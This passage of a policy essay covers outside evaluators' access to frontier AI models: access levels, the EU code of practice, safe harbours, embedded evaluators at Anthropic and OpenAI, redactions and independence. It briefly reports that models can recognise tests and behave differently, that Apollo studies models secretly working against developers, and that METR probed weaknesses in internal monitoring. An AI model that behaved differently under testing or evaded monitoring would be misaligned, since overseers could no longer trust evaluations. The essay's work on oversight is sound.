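If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester with AL1 has to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with AL2 can calculate the chance of that exact answer from the word probabilities. The calculation only covers wordings the tester has thought of, so the tester still needs to ask questions. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, because testers who know more about a model can find an innocent explanation for a surprising result.

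Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards of practice, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each. They read AL1 as "best practice" and the minimum for a frontier model, AL2 as "the state of the art", and AL3 as "more innovative" than that. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test. This is their interpretation, not the EU's, and they admit that the code leaves room for disagreement and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

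All three levels include at least the 20 business days specified in the code, so the week that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short for even the lowest level.

### Time and information

Testers who have a few days can run existing tests and look for obvious faults. They usually can't design a new test, or repeat one that went wrong. During a long test before release, however, the company may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may not be the one testers examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company in a hurry could partly compensate for a short test by giving testers deeper access to the model.

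Sharing information about a model can also save testers time. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, testers who have read its hidden instructions can tell whether it lacked the information or was instructed to decline. Companies can also share information without handing over documents. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Giving such an assurance takes very little effort, but its value depends entirely on the company's honesty.

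Even a long test of the finished model can miss the most serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the companies, with employee-level access. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it hoped to become such an evaluator, but its point about internal use is hard to answer, because no test of a released model could reveal what an earlier version did on the company's own computers.

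### Safe harbour

Researchers usually test a guardrail by trying to break it, which may violate the provider's terms. A safe harbour is a contractual or legal promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who test models in good faith and follow the companies' rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for the testing. The second promise is harder to keep because automated abuse detection can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers. The group suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give banned researchers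 a fair appeal.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers, provided the auditors follow established best practices. It also warned that a safe harbour should not leave victims with nobody to hold liable if, for example, a careless auditor leaks a company's secrets or damages its systems.

The EU code contains the broadest promise so far. As Charnock and colleagues explain, it requires companies to let outside evaluators monitor a model after release, with access to the version with the fewest guardrails and to its written reasoning. Under the code, this access should be free, and companies won't retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.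 They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

The code still protects only a small group. Each company chooses its own evaluators, though it has to publish its criteria, and evaluators get access to study a few severe risks. Other researchers have to rely on the ordinary terms, under which Anthropic can suspend an account on suspicion. A company's promise also binds only that company, so it can't stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data a researcher exposed, from taking legal action. Full protection would need a law.

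### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy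 Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the principles that OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before anyone published them. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

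| Assessor and host | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The same, and OpenAI must confirm anything that Apollo knows only from talking to staff |
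| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | The same, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | The same, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the staff's work. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security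 Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he is glad OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

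OpenAI has a reasonable argument for narrow access. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend giving evaluators only the information their task requires, since every extra person who can see a company's secrets might leak them or lose a password. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that works for several rival companies is an obvious target.

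Narrow access is harder to defend when it limits what the public learns about the greatest dangers. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds that this model deceives people, it can tell the board's committee but cannot publish the result. The restriction therefore keeps the public from learning what happens during internal use, the stage at which, according to Apollo, some of the worst risks may arise.

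Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals better with unwelcome results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the restrictions it works under "meta-transparency".

### METR's redacted report

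The first large test of these arrangements came on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the estimate for eleven weeks from August. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

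METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR based this partly on a benchmark index, which showed improvement 1.9 times as fast, though this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

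Readers can't fully check how METR got from the evidence to these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different estimate, and outsiders can't tell how large the difference might be.

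The redactions were much heavier than those for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information about the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR said that, except where that report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because competitors might benefit greatly from learning how a company doubled its rate of progress but would gain little from learning how it monitors its agents.

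Anthropic's reason is therefore believable, and it gives the same reason for restricting help with AI development in its public models. The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because the information that would help a rival most is often the information that would best show whether Anthropic is moving dangerously fast. Redaction rules based on confidentiality will tend to hide the strongest evidence of danger when that danger comes from the company's own success.

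Someone other than the host could read the full version. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sometimes sending complete findings to a regulator too. Review by a committee of the company's own foundation is better than no review, but a regulator or a second evaluator would be more convincing. Either could publish a single sentence saying whether the hidden evidence supports the public conclusions, without revealing any of that evidence.

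### How independent can a guest be?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

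Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its November report, but his comparison with banks is still a good one. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, because the examiner works for the government and has legal powers, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can choose not to invite them again.

Money is less of a problem for METR than it would be for most auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and by August it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A group that relied on free tokens for its daily work would risk losing them in a dispute with the provider.

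METR has published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found weaknesses. On the day of the November report, METR separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up. These findings are better evidence of METR's independence than the main estimate, because a company may not mind readers learning that its progress has doubled. They show that researchers can criticise a company that gives them access, though nobody outside can see which criticisms they have softened or left out.

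Goodfire's position is more awkward. It studies the internal workings of models, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in its favour, but most readers would worry about an auditor whose client has tried to buy it.

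*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's programme already covers conflicts of interest and waiting periods. The paper also proposes new ways of paying auditors and a body that could take away their accreditation. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a growing market for audits but would also have to follow the proposed rules.

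A government evaluator doesn't need a company's money but may still need its cooperation. Reports in September suggested that companies would deny Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models. In December, the institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their guardrails switched off. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-6.2 Astra in September, so it evidently kept giving the institute special access after the reports. This doesn't show what other companies have done, and a company that cooperated this time could still refuse next time.

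### What other researchers need

Embedded evaluation serves a few organisations, nearly all of which study whether AI systems are safe. Even if companies invited ten times as many evaluators, it wouldn't help most other researchers, whose work has different requirements.

| | Guardrail tester | Academic AI researcher | Social scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | A version with guardrails that the tester can switch on and off | Fine-tuning and word probabilities, sometimes internal activity | Usually the public version, sometimes one with fewer guardrails |
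| Time | Early access to each new version | Months with an unchanged version | An unchanged version until others have checked the results |
| Information | Which guardrail stopped a request | How the company trained the model, in outline | Which model gave each answer, and when guardrails changed |
| Legal protection | A safe harbour for breaking guardrails | Permission to train other models on the answers | Permission to study sensitive subjects |
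| Money | Little | Often a great deal | Usually little |
| Publication | After a fixed time for repairs | Without the provider's approval | Without the provider's approval |

A guardrail tester is a security specialist who attacks the model's own protections. The vetted cybersecurity programmes mostly serve people who use a model to examine their own networks, and approval for that work doesn't necessarily allow someone to attack the model. A tester who finds a trick that unlocks dangerous answers needs a place to report it and a promise that they won't lose their account for doing so. The provider needs time to fix the fault before the tester publishes, but that time needs a limit, such as the EU code's 30 business days. Otherwise, a company could hold back an embarrassing finding by delaying the fix indefinitely.

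An academic researcher might have developed a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity and want to know whether it works on a frontier model as well as on a small open one. This requires AL3, which no university is likely to get for a single experiment. But the researcher doesn't need to hold the weights. The provider could run the researcher's code on its own computers and return only the results, after checking that they reveal nothing about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues note that such methods keep the model on the provider's servers, though some of the tools for doing this privately still need to become more efficient. The main cost would be paying staff to check each experiment. A provider could limit that cost by accepting a fixed number of projects a year and letting an independent panel choose them.

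Social scientists are the easiest to help, because most of them need nothing secret. A provider could publish a dated list of changes to its classifiers and hidden instructions, saying roughly which subjects each change affected, without explaining how the classifiers work. A team that saw refusals fall in August could then check whether the provider had loosened a guardrail that month before concluding that society had changed. Keeping models available after retirement and adding a research-use addendum to the terms would solve two more of their problems.

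Some social scientists need data on how people use a model, which none of the three access levels includes. Charnock and colleagues list the information that providers could share about training data, settings, tests and guardrails, but they leave out usage because their list is meant for testing dangerous abilities. A psychologist who wants to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier can't find out by questioning the chatbot. The psychologist could ask volunteers to hand over their conversations, but people who agree may differ from those who don't. The provider's own records are a far better sample, but they are extremely private. With an ethics committee's approval, the provider could run an analysis the psychologist designed and release only totals for large groups. At present, readers mostly have to accept the provider's own studies of its users.

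EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her point is especially relevant to the social sciences. An embedded team is good at finding a hidden fault quickly, but its work is almost impossible for anyone else to repeat. If a hundred universities had ordinary access to one unchanged model, they could repeat each other's work without anyone's permission.

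### Research credits

Anthropic's science grants provide up to $50,000 in credits, and how much research that covers depends on the work. Suppose a sociologist has Fable 5 label 100,000 posts at its launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each post and its instructions take 500 tokens and each label takes 10, the job costs $550, and the largest grant would pay for it about 90 times. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of about $168 each, so $50,000 would pay for about 300 of them. A team comparing several models under many conditions could need that many runs for one study.

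Many labelling projects therefore need stable models and clear permission far more than they need credits. Credits matter more to researchers who run long experiments with agents, and to those in countries where $550 is a large part of a research budget.

Credits also let a provider influence which questions researchers ask. A company has little reason to pay for a study that is likely to embarrass it. A research council or foundation could buy the computing and choose the projects instead, though the provider's terms would still apply to how researchers used the model.

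### Is there a legal right to access?

The Digital Services Act already gives European researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data they need to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them, the company has to provide the data. The company can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides whether to change the request.

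These rules don't cover AI models themselves. A political scientist could use them to get data from a large social network on how AI-written posts spread, but they would give her no right to test the model that generated the posts. A chatbot that searches the web could come under the rules if the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine, but researchers would get data about the service, not the model's weights or a version without guardrails.

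Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to help. An academic could be one of those experts, but couldn't start an investigation alone. The code of practice comes closer to giving outsiders a right of access, since companies that sign it agree to let independent evaluators examine their models. It covers risks such as harmful manipulation, so a psychologist who studies persuasion might qualify, but a historian who wants to label old newspapers would not.

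A law for AI models could divide the work as the platform rules do. A regulator would decide who counted as a researcher and what each project needed, so companies would no longer choose who scrutinized their models. Most projects would need only an unchanged public model and a record of its guardrails, which a company could provide to thousands of people. The regulator could save its closest checks for the few projects that needed a version without guardrails or a view of the model's internals.
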